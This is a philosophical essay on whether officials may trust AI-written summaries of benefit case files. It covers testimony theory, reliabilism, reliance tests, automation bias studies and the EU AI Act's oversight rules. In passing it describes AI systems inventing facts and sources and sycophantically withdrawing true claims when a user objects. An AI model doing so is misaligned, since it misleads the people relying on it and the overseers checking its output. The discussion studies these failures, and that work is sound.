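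Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that reason alone can support it. Something can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's danger detector may go off mostly when there is no danger and still keep rabbits alive, so presenting the truth could be a function of reason that speakers often fail to fulfill. Burge used to think that perception was necessarily reliable in normal conditions, but gave this up by 2003. Graham thinks this leaves a gap in the argument, because much of what people tell us comes from what they have perceived. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge also came to regard it as a large mistake to think that testimony could justify a belief without any help from experience, since hearers must at least perceive the words. If the default right to believe what we are told depends on facts about human social life,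 as Graham suspects it may, it will be harder to extend to machines.

Burge extended this view to machines in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). His example was the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that no neighboring regions share a color. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and used a computer to check them, because there were too many to do by hand. For Burge, relying on the printout is like relying on memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma may build on it without first testing her memory, and she may likewise accept the printout unless she has reason to think the computer malfunctioned.

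The comparison works well for Appel and Haken's program because it did what they would have done themselves with enough patience. They knew which steps it was taking and why. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a language model turns a claimant's file into a summary, so the official's entitlement to trust the summary would have to come from the general argument.

Each step has a problem here. An AI summary is intelligible largely because the model learned from text written by rational people, so it is in a sense a sign of rational sources, but none of those people said that this claimant stopped work in March. Step 2 applies only if the system is itself rational. Even then, we would need to know that it makes claims only on matters where it is competent, as Burge expects of a rational person. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) finds two default entitlements in Burge's account, to rely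 on our own understanding of the words and to rely on the rationality of the source. The official reading a summary keeps the first, but that entitlement helps her only to learn what the summary means.

Burge's account also has the odd consequence that labelling AI output could make readers better informed but take away their right to believe it unchecked. As Graham explains the account, a hearer's trust has to be reliable only in normal conditions, roughly those in which humans evolved language and learned it as children. People who leave those conditions without noticing keep their entitlement. An official who mistakes an AI summary for a colleague's work could therefore be entitled to believe it, while an official who reads the label may have reason to think that conditions are no longer normal and so lose that entitlement.

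### Hardwig on depending on experts

John Hardwig argues that we have no better option than to trust people who know more than we do. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he describes a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. Many would not have known how their colleagues arrived at particular numbers. If knowing a result requires having all the evidence for it, none of the physicists knew what they had discovered. Hardwig concludes that relying on experts can be more rational than thinking for oneself, and that someone who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

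Of the arguments for trusting without checking, Hardwig's seems closest to the office's situation, since it begins with more work than any one person can check. But the physicists had checked the work between them, and each number came from someone who had done that part and could be asked about it. For an unchecked summary, the office has only the system, and whether the way it works can replace a person's reasons is a separate question. Hardwig also expects a layperson to have good reasons for believing that someone is an expert, so his argument supports the office's reliance on the system only if the office already has some reason to think the system summarizes files well.

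### If AI output is not testimony

Non-reductionists hold that hearers may trust testimony by default, so it matters to them whether an AI's summary counts as testimony. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) identifies three assumptions behind the common view that machines cannot testify. The first is that a testifier must intend to convey something. The second is that it must be open to criticism as a rational and responsible agent, whereas when a computer gives out false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used it. The third is that we must be able to trust it in the way we trust people, who can betray us.

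Freiman thinks these assumptions leave us without a good way to describe what we learn from chatbots, so he proposes a separate category, AI-testimony. It covers output that states something, that a machine generates and delivers with no other person directly involved, and that seems to its audience like human speech. Bell objects that this definition can exclude cases it should include. Suppose a student generates several essays with chatbots and hands one in, and her professor recognizes it as AI-written but learns something about Soviet media from it. The definition may exclude this essay because the student chose it, but her choice makes little difference to what the professor should believe. Even a perfect definition of AI-testimony would not settle whether we may believe it by default.

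The alternative is to treat an AI system as an instrument. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) reports Ernest Sosa's view that we have a kind of default justification for trusting our senses, which evolution gave us, but need some rational basis for accepting an instrument's readings, such as having used it successfully many times. If Sosa is right and the summaries are instrument readings, the default right to trust does not apply to them, and the office again has to look for a track record.

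Iizuka focuses on the reader rather than the machine. Someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 usually concludes that it is about 1:55. Similarly, an official who reads "stopped work in March" might conclude only that the file probably mentions March. She would then be treating the system as an instrument. If she simply believed that the claimant stopped work in March, she would be treating it as a testifier. This seems a fair description of how people use AI systems, since they switch between the two all the time. But it can't settle what the official has a right to believe, because taking a summary at face value doesn't give her the right to do so.

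Bell proposes keeping the ordinary concept of testimony and reasoning about AI systems as if they were testifiers, much as scientists study one system by using another as a model. This works when the feature being studied depends on properties that people and AI systems share, and no relevant difference interferes. For instance, we choose between two experts partly by asking how often each has been right, and we can do the same with two AI systems.

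The default right to trust what others tell us seems not to extend to AI output. Reid based the right on speakers' honesty, and Burge based it on their rationality and the sincerity he thought went with it. According to Bell, people have sincerity, vulnerability to the consequences of being wrong, and intentional states such as belief, and AI systems lack all three. A non-reductionist who wants to extend the right to machines would have to base it on something other than these traits.

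### The aliens' notebook

Critics say the default right is too generous even when no machines are involved. The best-known example is Lackey's, which Perrine quotes and tries to answer in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*. Sam is walking in a forest when he sees an alien drop what looks like a diary in English. He reads on its first page that tigers ate some of the explorers from the alien's planet. Sam has no evidence that this is false. But he knows nothing about these aliens, who may routinely deceive one another or write their fiction in the form of diaries. Their language might even look exactly like English but use "not" to affirm things.

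Lackey thinks it would be irrational for Sam to believe the diary, although non-reductionism seems to permit it. Perrine replies that Sam does have a defeater. As an adult, he knows many ways testimony can go wrong. Experience lets him dismiss most of them when dealing with people, but he has no experience of aliens, and he knows it. He should therefore doubt that the diary is reliable, and this doubt is enough to defeat the belief.

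Perrine denies that this is reductionism under another name, though it looks like it because Sam's trouble is that he has no evidence about aliens. In Perrine's view, the lack of evidence defeats Sam's belief only because Sam also knows that the source is radically new and understands how testimony can fail. If he had found the book without seeing who dropped it, he could have learned about the tigers from it. Defeaters often leave people worse off for knowing more, strange as that may seem. The person looking at the blue widget, for example, was better off before hearing about the blue light.

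I find Perrine's reply convincing, but it gives little support for trusting AI output by default. An AI system is less strange than an alien, since it uses ordinary English, people built it, and most officials will have used something similar. But when the office first installs a system to summarize its files, the officials know they have no experience with it on this task, and they know some of the ways such systems fail. By Perrine's reasoning, they should doubt the summaries until they have that experience. A local reductionist would give them the same advice, but for a different reason.

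### Who is looking out for reasons to doubt?

Fricker calls views like Burge's "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* (Herbert, 2025) illustrates this complaint with Sanford Goldberg's example of Polyanna, who believes whatever anyone tells her. When an honest speaker tells her something true, she has no reason to doubt it. But she would have believed it even if she did, so it seems wrong to say she knows it.

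Goldberg and David Henderson deal with Polyanna by adding a condition to the default right. Hearers must be alert enough that they would notice a defeater if there were one. They don't have to investigate every report. Goldberg thinks we do much of this monitoring unconsciously, by comparing what we hear with what we already believe.

This condition is harder to meet in the office than in conversation. An official who reads that a claimant is 140 years old will notice that something is wrong. But she has never met the claimant, so she has no beliefs that would conflict with an ordinary wrong date. The evidence against the date is in a file she won't open. If one file in 100 contains a letter that contradicts its summary, there are 1,000 such letters a month, and the office's 300 checks will typically find three. For the other 997, the officials are in much the same position as Polyanna, although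 they may be far less naive. When nobody reads a piece of software at all, even an error as obvious as the claimant's age of 140 can go unnoticed.

A non-reductionist could drop the condition. Herbert reads Burge as holding that only reasons available to the hearer can override the entitlement, and that hearers have no duty to look for them. But justification can't work this way, because the office could then protect its right to believe the summaries by canceling the 300 checks, its main source of evidence against them. A non-reductionist could instead count doubts that officials *ought* to have, given the evidence within their reach. Unread letters in the files would then matter, but officials could find out whether they had such a reason for doubt only by doing the checks they have no time for.

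Herbert has a different argument against requiring alertness, which is that hearers can be reliable without it. Social norms put pressure on people to tell the truth, so most of what they say is true, and someone who believes all of it will mostly be right. A simple model of Iizuka's shows how this works. Let *a* be the probability that a source's output is true, and *b* the probability that the reader judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The probability that an output is true, given that the reader believes it, is

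$$\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)(1-b)}.$$

If a source is right 60 percent of the time and a reader judges its claims correctly 90 percent of the time, 93 percent of the beliefs she forms are true. A discerning reader can therefore make up for a poor source. Her judgment adds much less when the source is good. If 98 percent of the output is true and the reader judges correctly 55 percent of the time, 98.4 percent of her beliefs are true, which is barely better than if she had believed everything, and she ignores nearly half of the true output.

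For errors that show up only in the file, officials can do no better than guess. This makes *b* 50 percent and reduces the formula to *a*, so their beliefs are exactly as reliable as the system, however carefully they read its summaries. Herbert expects *a* to be high because speakers are under social pressure to be honest. A company that sells an AI system is under some pressure too, but the system is not, so the office needs some other reason to think that *a* is high.

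The office could also rely on claimants to find some of the errors. Claimants know their own lives better than any official does, and their complaints would catch some mistakes that the 300 checks miss. But they have little reason to report mistakes that help them, and someone who receives only a refusal may never learn that the summary left out a medical report.

### When known errors are a reason to doubt

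Officials already know that AI systems make mistakes. This may give them a reason to doubt the summaries, but it is not enough on its own to defeat their trust. Everyone knows that people lie and misremember, and non-reductionists do not think that this defeats our trust in what people say. It matters how often a source is wrong, and about what.

The system that extracted facts from clinical notes did far worse in some categories than it did overall. An official using a different system cannot rule out the same problem in hers, although a test of her own system would be stronger evidence. Older evidence should count for even less. Iizuka doubted that chatbots were reliable enough to give us knowledge, but he was writing in 2023, and the systems have changed a great deal since then.

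I suspect that an official who knows all this should not take the summaries on trust, at least where an error would cost a claimant money. She could trust them again if something resolved the doubt, most obviously a good result from the office's own checks. A non-reductionist would then be relying on the same 300 summaries as a reductionist.

The remaining difference is that, on the strict reductionist view, the head of the office can't base her trust on what other people tell her about the system. A non-reductionist can let her believe an independent evaluator who reports that version 5 did well on files like hers, unless she has some reason to doubt the evaluator. This holds even if machines cannot testify, because the evaluator is a person. It could save the office a lot of work, though someone must still have tested version 5.

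## The view that trust depends on how the source works

Reliabilists think officials could be justified in relying on version 5 even if nobody had tested it. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the central idea that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. An official who believes version 5's summaries is therefore justified if it summarizes files accurately and unjustified if it doesn't, however careful she has been.

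Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that on a reliabilist view an AI system doesn't need to understand the truth, as long as it reliably tracks it. This removes an obstacle for non-reductionists, who based the right to trust on traits such as sincerity. Alvin Goldman, who developed reliabilism in the 1970s, used the example of an espresso machine. If today's good cup came from a reliable machine rather than a bad one that got lucky, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good.

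It is harder to say which process has to be reliable. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes they are looking at a computer. The process behind that belief could be described as visual perception, as visual perception in good conditions, or as visual perception at that very place and time. Likewise, an official who reads that a claimant stopped work in March is relying on version 5's summaries (perhaps right 97 percent of the time), on its employment dates (perhaps 99 percent), and on its reading of one employer's handwritten forms (perhaps 60 percent). If we narrow the process down to this one date, it is either always right or always wrong. The system that read clinical notes raises the same problem, because its accuracy varied so much between categories.

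### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply reliabilism to computer simulations, which may run through more steps than anyone could read. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its justification. If we had to survey those steps, we could hardly ever be justified in believing a simulation's results. Durán and Formanek answer that researchers are justified if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They accept four grounds for thinking so:

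- Verification and validation. Verification shows that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for results that several different models share. In one case, a simulation of individual Italians and a simulation of regional populations agreed closely on when an epidemic would peak, although the second had 5 to 10 percent more people affected.
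- A history of successes and failures with the techniques involved.
- The knowledge of experts, who choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within a plausible range.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak ground for trust by itself. They consider verification and validation stronger, but they have no way to measure how much each ground contributes.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the account to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Durán says this score could not justify believing that someone is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network does not take into account.

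The verdict seems right, but it fits awkwardly with reliabilism. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time, so a network that was right about 95 percent of new faces would seem to qualify. A better objection is that the network probably wouldn't be that accurate on new faces. A high score on one collection of photos may reflect how the researchers collected them, and what we know about crime is a strong reason to suspect this. Background knowledge then matters as evidence about whether the network would be as accurate on other photos.

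Durán also warns that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the local doctors' best judgment. The doctors may sometimes have been wrong. Still, as a local reductionist would say, a hospital in Seoul would have been unwise to rely on the system's reputation in the United States.

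### What an overseer still has to find out

Reliabilism separates being justified from being able to show it. This explains how small children can be justified in believing their parents without ever thinking about reliability. But the head of the office has to choose a supplier, and a reliable system and an unreliable one may look the same to her. Knowing that her officials will be justified if she picks the reliable one does not help her choose.

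Durán and Formanek partly concede this. Goldman's version does not require believers to know that the process is reliable. Theirs lets a researcher rely on a simulation without surveying its steps, but if she thinks a particular verification method is reliable, she must give reasons. The methods that support the simulation then need support themselves, in what they call a "retrospective reliability chain", and they admit that they cannot say where it ends. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) raises the related problem of how warrant passes from such methods to the computation.

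The office can rely on the four grounds less than a climate scientist can. Verification requires an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody has one for a good summary. The office could do robustness analysis by having two different systems summarize the same file, but both might make the same mistakes. The supplier can describe its history and its experts, but the office would have to take its word. Validation, the strongest ground available, means comparing summaries with files, which the office can do for 300 summaries a month.

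Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a track record also does not show whether a decision-maker should rely on the AI in the case at hand. The decision-maker can't check the prediction against the right answer, because someone who already had that answer wouldn't need the prediction.

So reliabilism saves the office some work, though less than it first appears to. Each official can be justified in trusting the system's output without studying the evidence herself, as long as the system is in fact reliable. One person can investigate its reliability for everyone. Knowing how the system works can also replace some checking. If the office learns that version 5 reads only the first 50 pages of a file, it has good reason to doubt the summaries of longer files even before checking any of them.

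### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys argues that reliability, understood as frequent success, can be too weak a standard. He thinks that if a face-recognition system with an excellent record wrongly places one innocent person at a crime scene, we may have to stop calling it reliable, even though its success rate has barely changed. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) replies that such errors happen when an indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing.

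Durán discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds into Flight 501. Its guidance software came from the Ariane 4 and used a number format too small for the new rocket's horizontal velocity. The software had worked well before, but nobody had adequately verified it for the new rocket's flight, so Durán can say that the evidence of its reliability had a gap. This defense works less well for a language model that leaves a medical report out of one summary but includes it in thousands of others, because investigators may find no comparable gap that explains the omission.

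A system can also be reliable enough for one purpose and not for another. Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, imagines a device that correctly identifies 95 percent of acids and 95 percent of bases. A researcher uses it on 15 samples and needs every reading to be right. The probability of that is only 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or about 46 percent, even though each reading is good evidence about its own sample.

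### Pritchard on reliability and safety

Duncan Pritchard objects more generally that we cannot gain knowledge just by trusting generative AI, even if it is highly reliable. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard 2026) starts from the difference between trusting people and trusting objects. A person who lets us down may betray our trust, whereas a car that won't start only disappoints us. We rely on both, but trusting a person involves more than relying on them. A client might rely on a slapdash tax adviser because the adviser's boss audits his work, and still not trust him.

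Pritchard thinks that an informant who deserves this kind of trust must at least believe what they say. He borrows Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but they would feel betrayed if they discovered that she believed none of what she taught. In his view, generative AI could not even be a candidate for such trust, because it mimics human reasoning without understanding the language it uses, and it can't believe a claim it doesn't understand.

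We might still trust AI as we trust an object. Pritchard says this kind of trust requires *safety*, which means that the outcome we rely on could not easily fail to occur. He contrasts safety with reliability, meaning a high probability of success. A parachute might open 99 percent of the time but have a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. He calls this parachute reliable but says nobody should trust it. Real parachutes come with a reserve so that a fatal failure could not easily happen.

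He then argues from safety to knowledge:

1. A belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Suppose you believe that your lottery ticket has lost because the odds are so long. You are almost certainly right, but you don't know it, since you would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. You can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes great care to print the right numbers.
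2. Generative AI usually gives accurate answers, but it can easily give false ones, including invented facts and sources.
3. So a belief that rests only on trust in generative AI is not knowledge.

Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge with AI if they check what it tells them. He limits his conclusion to current generative AI. However, he doubts that AI agents will be different, since people usually describe them as an extension of generative AI.

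The claim about mimicry is hard to reconcile with what AI systems did in 2026. They wrote new software and new mathematical proofs, and a computer can run the software and check every step of a formal proof. Work that passes these tests is correct in the respects tested, whatever happened inside the system. Even if the systems were not really reasoning, we could infer little from that about how easily they make mistakes. One of Pritchard's examples is that AI can describe an image wrongly after changes too small for people to see. The work he cites for this, by Su and colleagues, is from 2019, and people have visual illusions too. In any case, we can trust a good thermometer as an object, though it does not reason at all.

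Pritchard's second premise does not depend on mimicry, since AI systems still invent things. He attributes this to indifference to the truth, citing how readily they withdraw a false claim when a user objects. But a sycophantic system would withdraw a true claim just as readily, so this behavior may be better evidence of how a system responds to objections than of how it arrived at its answer.

The parachute also differs from the AI system because it nearly fails every time, while a system that sometimes invents a date has not necessarily come close to inventing the others. Suppose a file contains one clearly typed leaving date, and version 5 gives that date in each of 100 attempts. A belief in that date seems safe. If the date is on a smudged scan and the system's answer changes from one attempt to the next, a belief in the answer is unsafe even when it happens to be right. Pritchard could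 reply that an official who just trusts the system forms both beliefs in the same way, so neither is safe. Whether he is right depends on how narrowly we describe the official's method, which is the generality problem again.

The parachute example is also persuasive partly because the failure rate is so high. A 1 percent chance of death is intolerable whatever its cause. If a parachute failed only once in ten million jumps, it would be much less obvious that a skydiver should care how close the other jumps had come to failure. The head of the office, who mainly wants a low error rate, may similarly be satisfied with reliability.

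Safety matters more to the claimant. Pritchard observes that you would be appalled if someone tore up your lottery ticket just because it had probably lost. A claimant who loses benefits over a date in a summary could similarly complain that nobody checked that date, even if 98 percent of such dates are correct.

Even if Pritchard is right about knowledge, the office may need only justified belief. You are justified in expecting your lottery ticket to lose, and it would be sensible to budget for next month on that basis. So the lottery example does not establish his view that it is inappropriate to rely on an unsafe source at all.

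### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Suppose the office has established that version 5 is more accurate than its officials. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts two views on whether the officials should still use their own judgment. According to AI preemptionism, a user should let the output of a reliable enough system replace her own reasons. Preemptionists argue that if the system is right more often than she is, she will only make more mistakes by mixing in her own judgment. Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the output is a weighty reason that she considers along with her others.

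The views disagree less often than one might expect. Take a yes-or-no question on which the system is right 95 percent of the time and the official 80 percent. Assume that they make mistakes independently and that both answers were equally likely to begin with. When the two disagree, the probability that the system is right is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.80} \approx 0.83.$$

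An official who weighs the evidence properly will therefore side with the system, as a preemptionist would. But suppose she has a letter from the employer, and letters of that kind are wrong only once in 100 times. The letter favors its answer by 99 to 1, and the system favors the opposite answer by only 19 to 1, so the letter is about 84 percent likely to be right. The argument for preemptionism therefore doesn't justify ignoring the letter, though it does justify ignoring a hunch.

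Lange worries that users will assume the system has already taken such a letter into account, because it is usually right. He would have them withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The claim falls outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

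Otherwise, they should defer.

At the office's volume, one person could watch for the first two situations on behalf of everyone, and a second AI system could flag disagreements. The last situation requires officials to have reasons of their own. For most of the 99,700 unchecked summaries, officials have read nothing else about the claimant, so they have nothing to weigh against the summary, and weighing it amounts to accepting it.

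The office could have officials read each file before they decide, but that would take the half hour per case that the summaries are supposed to save. Ferrario and colleagues see a similar danger in human-AI teams. If a team predicts better only because its human members monitor the AI constantly or deliberate at length, the design may simply have shifted the burden onto them.

Lange thinks few current systems qualify for deference, though some medical-imaging systems with a narrow task and rigorous clinical validation come close. AI has improved since he wrote, but his standard also requires continuing checks on reliability and a way for users to notice when something is wrong, neither of which a better model provides by itself.

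Weighing would be more practical if officials knew which summaries were worth their time. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, point out that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognize its limits in a specific case. They want an AI system to make those limits visible when someone is deciding whether to rely on it.

### The reliance certificate

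Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, study recommendations that nobody can readily verify, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. Borrowing from theories of safety, they reason that a recommendation has more support if it holds up when the circumstances vary. They therefore ask a model many versions of the same question, and their *reliance certificate* uses four tiers of tests to estimate how far that support extends.

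| Tier | What the test changes | Result if the recommendation reverses |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing; the model answers the same question ten more times | No Warrant |
| T1 | The wording or the order of the options | No Warrant |
| T2 | The question becomes narrower, for example about engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | The question becomes broader or moves to a related case, such as high-school students | Basic Warrant |

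A recommendation fails a tier if it reverses even once, and receives Strong Warrant if it passes all four. A reversal at T2 may be correct. If a laptop is better for most students but a tablet is better for art students, the model should change its answer, and the user learns what to ask about.

Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 either-or questions about 22 topics. Even the recommendations of the best model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, received No Warrant on 25 questions and Strong Warrant on 36. Those of the small model llama-3.1-8b received No Warrant on 81. The researchers also put the questions to people, who tended to agree with each other more when a model's recommendation had stronger warrant. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the models, and a statistically insignificant 0.15 for llama-3.1-8b.

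A second dataset had 40 questions that experts had either sorted into the four categories or reviewed before the tests. The certificates matched the expected category 60 percent of the time for gpt-5.6-sol and 30 percent for gpt-4.1-nano. Chance would give about 25 percent.

The tests can also show that a confident answer has weak support. One question was whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. Two models reported 100 percent confidence, but they changed their answers both when the researchers repeated the question and when they rephrased it.

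However, a consistent answer may be false. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, but the certificate tests whether the answer could easily have been different. If version 5 reads every "03/04" as March 4 in files where it means April 3, it will give the same wrong date each time. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could receive Strong Warrant for everything and that more testing won't remove a systematic error.

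Weinberg's imaginary devices help explain when repetition is useful. One identifies acids and bases correctly 51 percent of the time, and its errors are random and independent. If a researcher takes about 6,800 readings of a sample, the majority will be right with a probability of roughly 95 percent. Another device is right 95 percent of the time but always repeats its first answer for a given sample, so further readings add nothing. A language model can make both random and consistent errors, and repeating a question reveals only the random ones.

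Agreement among people does not establish the truth either. Vardi and Sedoc's respondents split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train is more energy efficient per person. Both Claude models tested gave answers that passed all four tiers. The question has a factual answer once someone specifies the car, the train and the number of passengers, but finding it requires energy figures.

The office could adapt the first two tiers to its summaries by having version 5 extract the important dates from each file several times, under differently worded instructions. Even the full certificate takes only about 30 queries per question, so checking one question per summary would take about three million queries a month and almost no staff time. Officials could then open the files whose answers varied. They would probably find the smudged scan, but they would have no reason to open the files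 in which version 5 had confused March with April.

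## The view that human review at this volume is only nominal

An official who has no reason to open a file still signs the decision based on its summary. Skeptics about human review think the signature may do more harm than good, because claimants and courts may take it to mean that a person checked the facts, and because it helps determine who gets the blame if the facts are wrong.

How much a signature is worth depends on how many errors the signer catches. Suppose that a share *p* of the summaries are wrong, and that officials catch a share *d* of the wrong ones and never reject a correct one. The share of signed summaries that are wrong is then

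$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

If 2 percent of summaries are wrong and officials catch half of those, about 1 percent of the signed summaries are wrong. Officials catch none of the errors that show up only in files they don't open, so their signatures add no assurance against those errors.

### Naito's case for using less AI

In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito (2026) argues that review will become a formality wherever the law holds people liable for what AI systems produce, people can examine only so much in an hour, and competition keeps increasing AI output. The reviewers then become what Elish (2019) called a "moral crumple zone". They absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. If version 5 leaves out a medical report and a claimant loses his benefits, the inquiry may start with the official who signed the refusal,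 although she did not choose the system and had no time to read the file.

Patent offices provide some evidence that review gets worse when reviewers are rushed. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

The effects of overload can also be hard to see. If output doubles and the share of errors that reviewers catch halves, they report as many errors as before but miss more than twice as many. Managers who watch only the reports would see nothing wrong. Naito expects the missed errors to pile up until a lawsuit or an accident exposes many of them at once.

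Naito uses an example about drug approval to argue that better AI would not solve this problem. A regulator that receives 1,000 applications a year and wrongly approves a harmful drug in 0.1 percent of cases makes one mistake a year. If AI raises the number of applications to 100,000 and better screening lowers the error rate to 0.01 percent, the regulator makes ten. Naito concludes that institutions should limit AI output to what people can really review. As AI improves, they would then give it less autonomy in fields where mistakes are very harmful.

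The example leaves out the benefits. A hundred times as many applications would presumably include many more good drugs, and those might save far more people than the ten bad ones harm. Naito replies that in such fields society judges by the absolute number of serious failures. This may be true of public opinion, but it isn't a good enough reason to give up the useful drugs.

The source of the volume also matters. *Flow-by-Flow* restricts the argument to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents and court filings. It excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the number of patients doesn't grow just because diagnosis gets cheaper. The office is more like the medical case, since it needs 100,000 summaries because it has 100,000 cases. Cutting the error rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would cut the number of wrong summaries from 2,000 to 200. A cap of 300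 summaries would leave people to read the other 99,700 files, and they would make mistakes too. The cap makes more sense if claimants start using AI to file many more claims.

### What Article 14 asks

The AI Act's *Article 14* will apply to some high-risk systems from December 2027 and to others from August 2028. It requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

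- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation to disregard or override the output;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

None of this requires anyone to read every output. The overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and lawmakers said so explicitly when they wanted each result checked. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the law allows exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

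AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, takes a similar view in a non-binding guide. One of the guide's two main examples is an automatic system for granting aid. The agency accepts that people often cannot intervene in every decision, and that it may not be desirable for them to do so. It calls for stricter verification and governance where people can exercise less oversight.

The head of the office could probably do much of what Article 14 requires with 300 checks a month, figures on complaints and a way to switch version 5 off. The power to override a particular summary is more of a problem, because officials have it for all 100,000 summaries but mostly lack the information they need to know when to use it. Since the article requires *effective* oversight, a regulator could reasonably decide that signing an unread summary doesn't count.

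### Do reviewers catch the errors they see?

Automation bias can make even a careful reading less useful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers. The review cautions that these figures do not carry over directly to practice, because the AI product was simulated.

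Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians made 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

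In 48 of these decisions, the physicians' first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign citation support at random, and a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the citations more generously. Still, the result is worrying for an office whose summaries come with page references. Its officials may also be easier to mislead than the physicians, who had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's.

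The study's counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, so the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer. They avoided 31 of CORA's errors but answered wrongly in 67 cases where CORA was right. Reviewers can evidently reduce accuracy by trusting a system too little as well as too much.

Other experiments found smaller effects or studied their causes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the percentage of tumor cells in a sample was above 25 percent. AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent, and to correct a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct judgments more often, but when they did, it seemed to make their estimates worse. The 7 percent understates the danger of wrong advice, since the 560 assessments include those in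 which the AI was right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, as it does when an office worker has to open the file to correct a summary.

Reviewers do catch some errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted, including omissions. If officials did as well on summaries with a 2 percent error rate, between 1.3 and 1.5 percent of the summaries they signed would still be wrong. This improvement is modest, but it is enough that human review isn't worthless when people actually do it.

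### Workload and skill

Field studies suggest that people are doing less review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people in software development, 77.8 percent said they had more code changes to review since AI-written ones became common. Reviewers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described fatigue, shallow or missed reviews, and subtly wrong changes. Bodkin and colleagues examined code from 224 organizations and found that by June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of the early-2024 rate for all code when the code was AI-assisted, and to 46 percent when it was not. Some of the drop may be because the code needed less correction, but that is unlikely to explain most of it.

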